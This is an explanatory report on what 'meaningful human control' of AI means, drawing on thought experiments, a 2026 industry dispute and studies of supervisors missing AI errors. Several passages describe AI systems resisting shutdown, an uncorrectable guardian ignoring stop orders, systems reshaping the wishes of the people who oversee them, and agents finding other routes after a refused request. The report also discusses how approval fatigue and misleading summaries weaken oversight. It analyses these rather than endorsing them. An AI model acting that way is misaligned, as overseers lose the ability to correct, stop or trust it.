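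Delegation also gives the overseer an agent to steer. She used to face 16 kinds of trouble with invoices, but the agent can behave in thousands of ways. If its aims match the company's, she seldom needs to respond. If they don't, she can again only allow or stop what it does, while it has far more responses available than she has. She could use other AI systems to check it, but then she needs some reason to trust those.

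### The case for thin control over a superior system

If a system is better than people at nearly everything, nobody can match its variety or follow its work. Thin control may still be enough if people keep the final say on its goals, rule out the worst outcomes and can reverse whatever else goes wrong. They would not need to judge each decision, because the consequences of a bad one would be limited or temporary.

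People could plausibly steer AI systems more capable than they are, because they can judge results they couldn't produce themselves. Most people cannot build a refrigerator, but they can tell when the milk has gone warm and send the refrigerator back. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has total control, since people miss trains and governments lose elections. In their view, what matters is whether a failure dies out or grows. They suggest that organisations treat AI systems like staff, giving them more responsibility in small steps and demoting them when they do a job worse than whoever did it before.

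*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that imagines a good future with superintelligent AI, takes the idea much further. In it, Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research she cannot understand, yet she is "meaningfully in control". Every morning her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, explains the company's work in terms she can understand, using models and demonstrations prepared overnight. She needs to know how the research will affect the world she recognises, but not how it works. An international institution led by people sets the values and laws for all powerful AI systems. People can always tell the systems to stop doing something or change their values, even when the systems are convinced that people want the opposite.

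Alice has more control than it first appears. She has little over any single piece of research, but she understands what the company as a whole is doing to people, judges that by her own values and can redirect it. She also works hard at this. The essay warns that if everyone in her position stopped trying, the arrangement would eventually fail, though it might take a very long time.

Alice also depends heavily on SuperMind's good behaviour. The story takes place after people can no longer force AI systems to act against their training. A human official named Charlie questions Bob regularly, but he could not catch a superintelligence that intended to deceive him. The essay relies on other AI systems, some from a different company, to do that. It openly assumes that researchers have solved the technical problems, so it shows that people could direct a system they do not understand if its training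 had succeeded. It gives no reason to expect that the training will succeed, or that Alice would find out if it failed.

### Switches that nobody can afford to use

Even a switch that works may become too expensive to use. Suppose ten clerks stand ready to replace the payments agent, and each can make 200 payments a day by hand. Stopping the agent then costs the company little. After a few good years the company keeps only two clerks, so stopping the agent would leave 1,600 payments unmade every day. If each late payment costs £20 in penalties and lost goodwill, a day without the agent costs £32,000. The reviewer still has the same switch and the same authority to use it, but she would now do better to leave the agent running even if its mistakes were costing £30,000 a day.

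Klarna could reverse its decision because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers. A hospital whose doctors had not read a scan for 20 years would find it much harder to go back. Switching AI suppliers may not help much either if the new system has the same faults. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses bought access to, and they worry that similar models have similar blind spots.

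Dependence may also weaken people's say over goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. If AI systems do the work better, that need disappears, and leaders who insist on keeping people involved will lose out to those who do not. Each step may be sensible for the company or government that takes it. This is a forecast about incentives, and laws or voters might still stop the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

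A capable system might also try to stop people from switching it off. Being shut down would prevent it from finishing almost any task, so staying on could serve its goal even if it had nothing like a fear of death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites a 2022 analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of how systems whose aims conflict with people's might come to seek more control over their surroundings. It also notes that not every capable system will necessarily do so. The payments company can easily guard against this by keeping the bank's power to freeze the account out of the agent's reach, but that defence is not available once AI systems run the banks as well.

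People can keep it practical to stop an AI system, but they have to spend money on this in advance. The company could retain all ten clerks and stop the agent one day a month so the clerks can practice. A competitor that dismissed its clerks would have lower costs, at least until something went wrong, so the company may need a law that binds both.

### Wishes that the system has shaped

Having the final say on goals gives people less control if the system influences what they want. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. In another experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in debates on political and social questions when it had basic demographic details about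 the person it was addressing.

These effects come from systems much weaker than SuperMind. They do not show that anybody lost control, since teachers, friends and newspapers also change people's minds, often for the better. The danger is greater when a system's success depends on people's approval, because it can earn that approval either by giving them what they want or by changing them until they want what is easy to provide. *What Success Might Look Like* therefore stipulates that AI systems must not try to make human feedback more predictable by controlling the people who give it. But in the same story AI systems control the flow of information to people, so people would have trouble noticing a breach.

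The payments agent could do this on a small scale without any intention to manipulate. Suppose its weekly report puts the savings from late payment at the top of the first page and suppliers' complaints in an appendix. After a year, the finance director cares more about these savings than she used to, and she changes the agent's goals to match. The agent faithfully carries out her decision, but she might have decided differently after a morning on the phone with her suppliers.

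Thin control does not protect the finance director here, because she sees nothing she would want to stop. She needs to know something about how the agent affects her, from a source it does not control, and she needs time to reconsider. Chin and colleagues recommend moving slowly on the largest goals. They also suggest that AI systems should advise on strategy but not decide it, because people may need years to recognize a bad strategy but can check an everyday decision almost at once.

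### The guardian nobody can correct

A hypothetical AI guardian runs the hospitals, the courts and the economy. It is wise and honest, and people live longer and get more of what they want than they would under any human government. But nobody can correct it. It ignores orders to stop or change because it judges, rightly, that obeying them would make life worse.

Some people who work on AI find roughly this kind of future acceptable. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people she met in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her he did not prefer it, but it was much better than everybody dying.

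On the definition given by Chin and colleagues, the guardian's people lack control, even though they set goals and reach them. First, the ability to set and reach goals has to include goals they might adopt later, and they could not replace the guardian if they decided to. Second, if the guardian would keep them healthy whatever they decided, their health does not depend on their decisions, so they do not control it.

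Whether they should mind is harder to say. The practical reason to mind is that nobody could know beforehand that the guardian was wise, and a mistake would be permanent. *What Success Might Look Like* argues that people should keep the power to correct AI systems because human values are vague and keep changing. If people later found a permanent arrangement that deserved their trust, they could still adopt it. This is a good argument against any guardian that people might build, but it does not apply to the imaginary one, which is wise by definition.

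The remaining objection to the imaginary guardian is that people should govern themselves even if they do it worse. Many people feel this way about a kind and competent dictator. But governing worse leads to losses, including the deaths of patients whom the guardian would have cured. Somebody who would accept a slightly worse economy in exchange for self-government might not accept a million deaths a year. People don't have to make that choice while they can get much of the benefit from systems they can still correct.

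### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over these questions on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to her sources, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for the guardian. They think that if AI proves to be better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control.

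Mills connected this view with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

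Executives at competing companies had been objecting to the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month. According to *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (Сизов, 2026), he said there that the open question was how to prevent an accidental or deliberate handover under pressure from what other companies might do.

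Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks more autonomy in such tasks would save many lives in some cases, but that society may need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

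Amodei also accused competitors of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

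The companies of Amodei, Altman and Wang all build AI systems that take over human work, and all three men reject handing society over to AI, so that rejection alone does not distinguish their positions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a different kind of agreement in a lecture at Harvard the month before. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will take over institutions, because they think it inevitable rather than good. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, criticizes the whole industry from outside, arguing that democratic control is incompatible with a race to replace people with machines, since nobody voted for the race.

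Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, and resembles the one Chin and colleagues make between high-level and low-level goals. It explains how someone can want AI to drive every car and still want voters to decide where cars may go. But the life-critical decisions he said people would want to turn over include both tasks, such as steering a car around a child, and decisions that are partly governing, such as which patients get scarce organs.

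People can also hand over government by handing over enough tasks. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Writing one program is only a task, but a company that can no longer work without an AI programmer has less say over what that AI does next. Amodei's proposed limit on AI that builds AI would address this if he or a government defined the limit and somebody outside the company could enforce it.

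## The view that the phrase should be split up or dropped

Sceptics say that the phrase "meaningful human control" wins agreement because each party reads its own policy into it. Dario Amodei later echoed this complaint in November 2026, when he said that his competitors repeat slogans about "human control" without changing their products. Most sceptics want people to say more exactly what they are asking for, and a few would replace the phrase.

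### Three states and one promise

In *A Meaningful Floor for “Meaningful Human Control”*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagines three states that all accept the principle. State X thinks it requires a person to approve every action of a weapon. State Y thinks an operator must be able to veto those actions. State Z thinks that writing the weapon's program is control enough. If a manufacturer offered all three a gun that finds and fires at vehicles by itself while an operator watches, X would have to refuse it, Y could buy it, and Z could buy it and use it without an operator. All three would have kept their promise, but the promise would not have changed what any of them did.

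Defining "meaningful human control" in more detail may only shift the dispute to the words in the definition. Horowitz and Scharre's standard requires informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training, and Crootof expects states to argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead. Just Security warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

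The phrase can also make an argument circular. Crootof notes that some campaigners now define autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control. If they then argue for a ban because nobody can meaningfully control such weapons, they assume what their opponents dispute. Masoud Zamani's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) finds a similar problem in Article 36's original paper, which first treats meaningful human control as a commitment for governments to make and then uses the phrase almost as a definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

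Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". He objects that a person can have the means of control without any duty to use them, such as "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". A mindful operator pays attention, notices when she is tired or biased, and questions everything the machine reports. After an accident, investigators could ask whether she had met that standard.

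"Mindful" would be useful for judging operators, but it is hardly clearer than "meaningful" and it covers less, since an operator can be attentive while her screen shows her nothing useful. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which seems to rule out defences that must fire within seconds. He concedes that it may be too late to replace "meaningful".

### Whose control, and over what

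In 2023 the philosopher Scott Robbins analyzed the phrase word by word to identify the different ways people can lack control, rather than to find the phrase's true meaning.

"Meaningful" may describe the human. For example, a healthy, sober adult with no medical training is the wrong person to control software that reads X-rays. It may also describe the control, as most writers assume. Eyal Weizman, who runs an organisation that investigates war crimes, lost his permission to travel to the United States after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. An official told Weizman that he did not know why, and that he would need 15 years of Weizman's travel history to find out whether he was a threat. More time to review the flag would not have helped the official, because he could not see the reasons for it. "Meaningful" may also describe the things people want to control, such as what counts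 as good or beautiful.

The "human" is usually the operator, but Robbins adds designers, governments and the people whom a system affects. For example, a cyclist at a junction tries to catch a driver's eye and decides what to do next based on whether he has seen her. She can no longer rely on eye contact when the car drives itself, even if its passenger is watching the road. "Human" can also describe a style of control. Robbins reads Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition this way, since a machine could respond to human reasons without any person taking part in the decision.

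People may want "control" over the data that trained a system, the information it receives, its outputs or where society allows its use. One algorithm for detecting skin cancer worked badly on dark skin. Only ten of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour showed darker skin. A doctor can't tell this from the diagnosis alone, but one who knows about the training data can give the result less weight for a dark-skinned patient.

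The same questions have different answers for each party involved with the payments agent. The reviewer can stop its outputs and the software firm chose its training data, but a supplier whose money the agent holds controls nothing. The company can still truthfully say that the payments are under human control.

### Decisions to keep from machines

Robbins thinks that most of the debate starts too late. He argued in his thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), that people must decide what machines should be used for before deciding how to control them. He would let machines describe things but not evaluate them. For example, a camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person would have to decide whether the man is suspicious. That person can check the description and is accountable for the judgement.

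*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) gives four reasons against leaving evaluation to machines. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. Machines that evaluate could also change people's values. Finally, people assess a judgement by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply.

In his thesis, Robbins rejects the obvious remedy for the last problem, which is to demand an explanation. An explanation would let people check that the machine had used acceptable criteria, but he argues that if they already know which criteria the decision needs, they don't need machine learning. This seems too quick, because the reviewer may be unable to list every sign of fraud and still recognise an unacceptable criterion when she sees it, such as a supplier's foreign name.

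The claim about measurement is only partly right. A court that jails a man because software rates him high-risk never learns whether he would have offended if released. But researchers can test the ratings on people whom courts released, although those people may differ from the ones in jail. Suspected fraud is even easier to check, because someone can call the supplier.

Describing is also hard to separate from evaluating. "Loitering" suggests that a man has no good reason to be there. "Has stood by the door for 20 minutes" is more neutral, but somebody still chose to have the machine report that and not the rain he may be sheltering from.

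Even so, the proposal is more practical than it sounds, because Robbins seems to accept machines applying standards that people have written. The company could tell its agent to hold any payment to an account less than 30 days old, since people would have decided what counts as suspicious. But the company could not use a fraud score that software had learned from old payments on grounds nobody could state, even if the score caught twice as many frauds. Whether the company should accept that limit depends on why it wants human control.

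### What control is for

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that people discuss who should exercise control, and when, without asking why. She distinguishes five purposes for human control, which can call for different arrangements.

| Purpose | What the arrangement should achieve | Where people should act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Fewer mistakes and less harm | Wherever tests show that a person helps most |
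| Responsibility and accountability | Somebody answers for harm, or people can find out why the system decided as it did | At various stages, as long as the assignment is clear |
| Morality and dignity | A person decides whether to impose grave harm | At the end of the chain, as the immediate cause |
| Democratic engagement and consent | The people affected can understand, accept or challenge decisions | Partly among those people themselves |
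| Institutional stability | The public trusts the institution | Where their presence reassures the public |

The purpose also determines what the system has to explain. A user who cares about safety may need to know only when not to trust it. Someone who takes responsibility for its results needs enough information to form a justified belief about them. A prisoner seeking parole needs a way to challenge his own risk rating, which the software may not give him even if its error rates are low and equal across racial groups.

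Unlike the other purposes of human control, institutional stability may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic suggests that a backup driver might make pedestrians trust a self-driving car even if the driver did not make it safer, but leaves open whether that is a good reason to have one. Pedestrians who trusted such a car because they thought the driver could save them would be mistaken.

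A warship's missile defence shows how the purposes can conflict. Suppose it stops 98 of every 100 incoming missiles when it fires by itself, but only 90 when an officer must approve each shot, and it mistakes aircraft for missiles no more often than the officer does. It is then safer to leave the officer out. An article in War on the Rocks argues more generally that ships' defences may work less well with a human in the loop.

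The system could shoot down an airliner. If accountability means compensation, a law can make the navy pay whether or not anybody was at fault, but if it means blame, there may be nobody to hold responsible, since no one chose to fire at the airliner. The system does worst on dignity, because according to Davidovic, most accounts of dignity require a human being to be the "proximate cause" of a death. The navy could meet that requirement by putting the officer back, but then eight more missiles in every hundred would get through.

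Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, divide the matter somewhat differently, into roles for a human that include correcting errors, providing resilience, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and bearing accountability. They want policymakers to choose among such roles and regulate the person and machine as one system, instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". Their list only partly overlaps with Davidovic's, so people who agree to split the phrase may still disagree about how to split it.

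### Why no single amount can be enough

The question of how much control is enough has no answer unless the purpose of the control is specified. If safety, blame and dignity need different things, an arrangement that is enough for one may not be enough for another.

The most demanding purpose can set the standard for the others only if additional control never does harm. In that case, if safety needed three units of control, responsibility five and dignity eight, eight units would satisfy all three. On the warship, additional control can do harm, and dignity requires more involvement from the officer than safety allows. The navy therefore has to decide which matters more.

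The units are also misleading because they suggest that everybody wants different amounts of the same thing. A prisoner's power to challenge his rating is a different kind of control from a judge's power to overrule it, and the judge could have complete control while the prisoner has none.

The argument does not show that every amount of control is arbitrary. There may be a fairly definite answer to how much is enough once somebody has specified the system, the purpose and the people who are to have control, and rules that scale control with risk are attempts to supply one. The argument also does not favour thin or thick control in general. Thin control can be enough for a navy that only has to pay compensation, while dignity, at least in its demanding form, requires someone who understands and judges the particular case.

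### What open standards can do

Lawyers have a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, which is that the law already relies on open terms. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and no statute lists everything this involves. Courts decide case by case until drivers and insurers know roughly what to expect. The laws of war also contain open terms, including the bans on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" or that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Crootof thinks a ban on weapons nobody can meaningfully control could be a useful addition. It would rule out the extremes, leave room for honest disagreement in between, and become more specific through state practice. Open terms can also adapt to weapons that nobody foresaw.

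A shared phrase can also keep a negotiation going. Crootof observes that states often find it easier to accept a vague principle and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. UNIDIR valued the phrase as a common language for governments and publics with little technical knowledge. Roff and Moyes describe a concept whose details were left open to allow negotiation. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Moyes has since presented it as a starting point for states' commitments.

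But judges decide what reasonable care means, and they hear both sides, publish their reasons and make the losers pay. No court does this regularly for autonomous weapons, so the armies that use them supply most of the practice that would define the standard, and that practice can evidently lower it. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems. Operators of such systems are typically in the loop in manual mode and only on the loop in automatic mode. Bode reports in *Air defence systems set problematic precedents* (2021) that decades of developing and using these systems have gradually diminished meaningful human control in particular situations. According to Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), this has shaped an emerging norm of what counts as appropriate.

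Crootof's example of landmines supports the same conclusion. Campaigners argued that the law already forbade anti-personnel mines as indiscriminate, and the United States answered that mines which deactivate themselves are not indiscriminate. That open term did not settle the dispute, but the 1997 treaty settled it for the states that joined by banning anti-personnel mines outright.

The comparison with reasonable care works better outside war. A family that loses a benefit can go to court, where a judge can ask whether the official actually read the file, and other offices can learn from the ruling. Such rulings might give "meaningful" a fairly definite content.

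Crootof also rejects any reading of the phrase that puts human control first when doing so would increase the danger to soldiers and civilians. For instance, a precision-guided munition would in many cases be safer for both sides than a bomber with a human pilot. Her restriction makes sense for anybody who wants control for the sake of safety. Somebody who wants it for the sake of dignity will object, correctly, that Crootof has ranked safety above dignity. Her defence of an open phrase relies on the kind of distinction between purposes that Davidovic asks for.

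### Keeping the phrase and naming the purpose

Given these replies, vagueness alone looks like a poor reason to drop the phrase. It still rules out the fire button and the weapon that roams at will, and courts or negotiators would have to interpret any replacement too. Roff, in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" amount to essentially the same thing. Robbins and Davidovic want people who use the phrase to say what they mean by it, not to give it up.

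That demand still holds, because an engineer cannot build meaningful human control without knowing who is to have it, over what and for what purpose. The conflict between purposes also remains. On the warship it arises because missiles fly fast and people decide slowly, and no court can remove it by interpretation. The worry about practice remains serious wherever the people who apply the standard also decide whether they have met it.

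Splitting the phrase also carries a risk, because an organisation that chooses its own purpose can choose the one that is easiest to meet. The payments company could say that its reviewer is there for accountability, give her a title and 14.4 seconds per payment, and report that it has achieved its aim. If the demand is for meaningful control in general, a supplier can still object that something is missing before anyone has worked out what it is.

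The company would do better to write down several purposes and what each requires. For example, to prevent fraud, the reviewer phones suppliers to confirm new bank details. To let suppliers object, a clerk gives them a reason within two days for every payment the agent holds. If the calls delay money that small firms need for wages, the finance director has to decide which purpose takes priority and sign the decision.

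## Whether human supervisors catch errors

Most of the views above rely on a person to notice when a system is going wrong and step in. A stop switch does little good if the person holding it doesn't notice a problem. Researchers usually test whether people notice errors by planting some in a system's output and counting how many are caught.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a similar problem in the 1940s. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing more of the double steps, although they had no other task.

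Automation also gives people a reason to relax. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice.

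In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the second effect by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

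Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general difficulty in ignoring bad advice. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that people had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

### Rules that take oversight for granted

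In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies help agencies justify using flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations as reported by Martech Zone. Combinations beat that benchmark when people alone outperformed the AI, and fell short of it when the AI alone was better. A team can do better than its human member alone and still do worse than the AI, though writers often misquote the result as saying that combinations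 do worse than either alone.

Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used the kind of AI they now supervise. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later medical trials, which show a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

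This evidence concerns average accuracy. A supervisor who makes a system slightly less accurate on ordinary cases might still be worth having if she stops the few errors that matter most, so evidence about what people do when the system is wrong is more informative.

### Recruiters who had been warned

European law relies on human oversight to protect people from discrimination by AI, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether that oversight works. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals'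 pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

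The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as often as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI led professionals to favour men instead and also biased their choices against Italians.

Yet these professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The overrides partly reflected the professionals' own preferences and did not cancel the AI's discrimination, though an employer who counted only overrides would have thought the oversight was working well.

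HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants saw simulated AI recommendations and then chose three of five candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors have more expertise to draw on than a recruiter who knows only six facts about each candidate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

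Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that around 70% of participants consulted the AI, so some may never have seen the errors.

The other group received correct advice, so the trial does not separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that separates the two effects, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

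### People who supervise AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent have to judge its actions as well as its advice, and they sometimes review hundreds of actions in one sitting. *Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving requests without scrutiny after seeing too many of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified it as a core vulnerability.

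The best-known field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without their approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions.

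Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without asking also gives people more to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The data don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

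Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published six months later, describes an experiment that measured how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each coding session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

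The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943, although a person who saw fewer requests might have paid more attention to each. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it was using to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier.

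Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users supervise poorly, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them.

Subtler errors are harder to catch, even for people who are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

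### Why people miss errors

The most obvious explanation is lack of time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect after they had found it. Experiments that put people under time pressure have had inconsistent results, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the effect may depend on the task. Still, any check must take some minimum time, and the reviewer with 14.4 seconds per payment cannot phone a supplier, however alert she is.

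Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

When errors are rare, a vigilant reviewer can also raise many false alarms for each error she catches. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's payments is fraudulent, or two of the 2,000 it makes each day. If the reviewer catches one of the two and wrongly holds 1% of the honest payments, she stops 21 payments a day, 20 of them false alarms. After a month of apologising to honest suppliers, she will probably hold fewer payments, including fewer fraudulent ones.

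Errors are harder to see when the output is plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, studied how people check an agent that searches the web. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, but a sensible plan can still go wrong in one step. In the first of the three studies, people asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer.

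Sometimes the supervisor sees too little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The Singapore Consensus notes that attackers could exploit this by producing harmless-looking summaries for the reviewer.

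Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to catch errors. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while taking away the practice that would prepare them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. In programming, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that writes code for people with a chatbot that makes them write it themselves. The agent produced better code at first, but its users understood the code less well, which made it harder for them to work with later.

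Skill in the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers resolved 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 16.7%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The last mechanism is pressure to agree. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were under pressure to deliver. Refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents look for another way to finish the task. A tired supervisor who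 refuses can therefore expect more requests, though she may later be blamed if she approves.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people a system's reasoning may not help them catch more errors, though many designers hope it will. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

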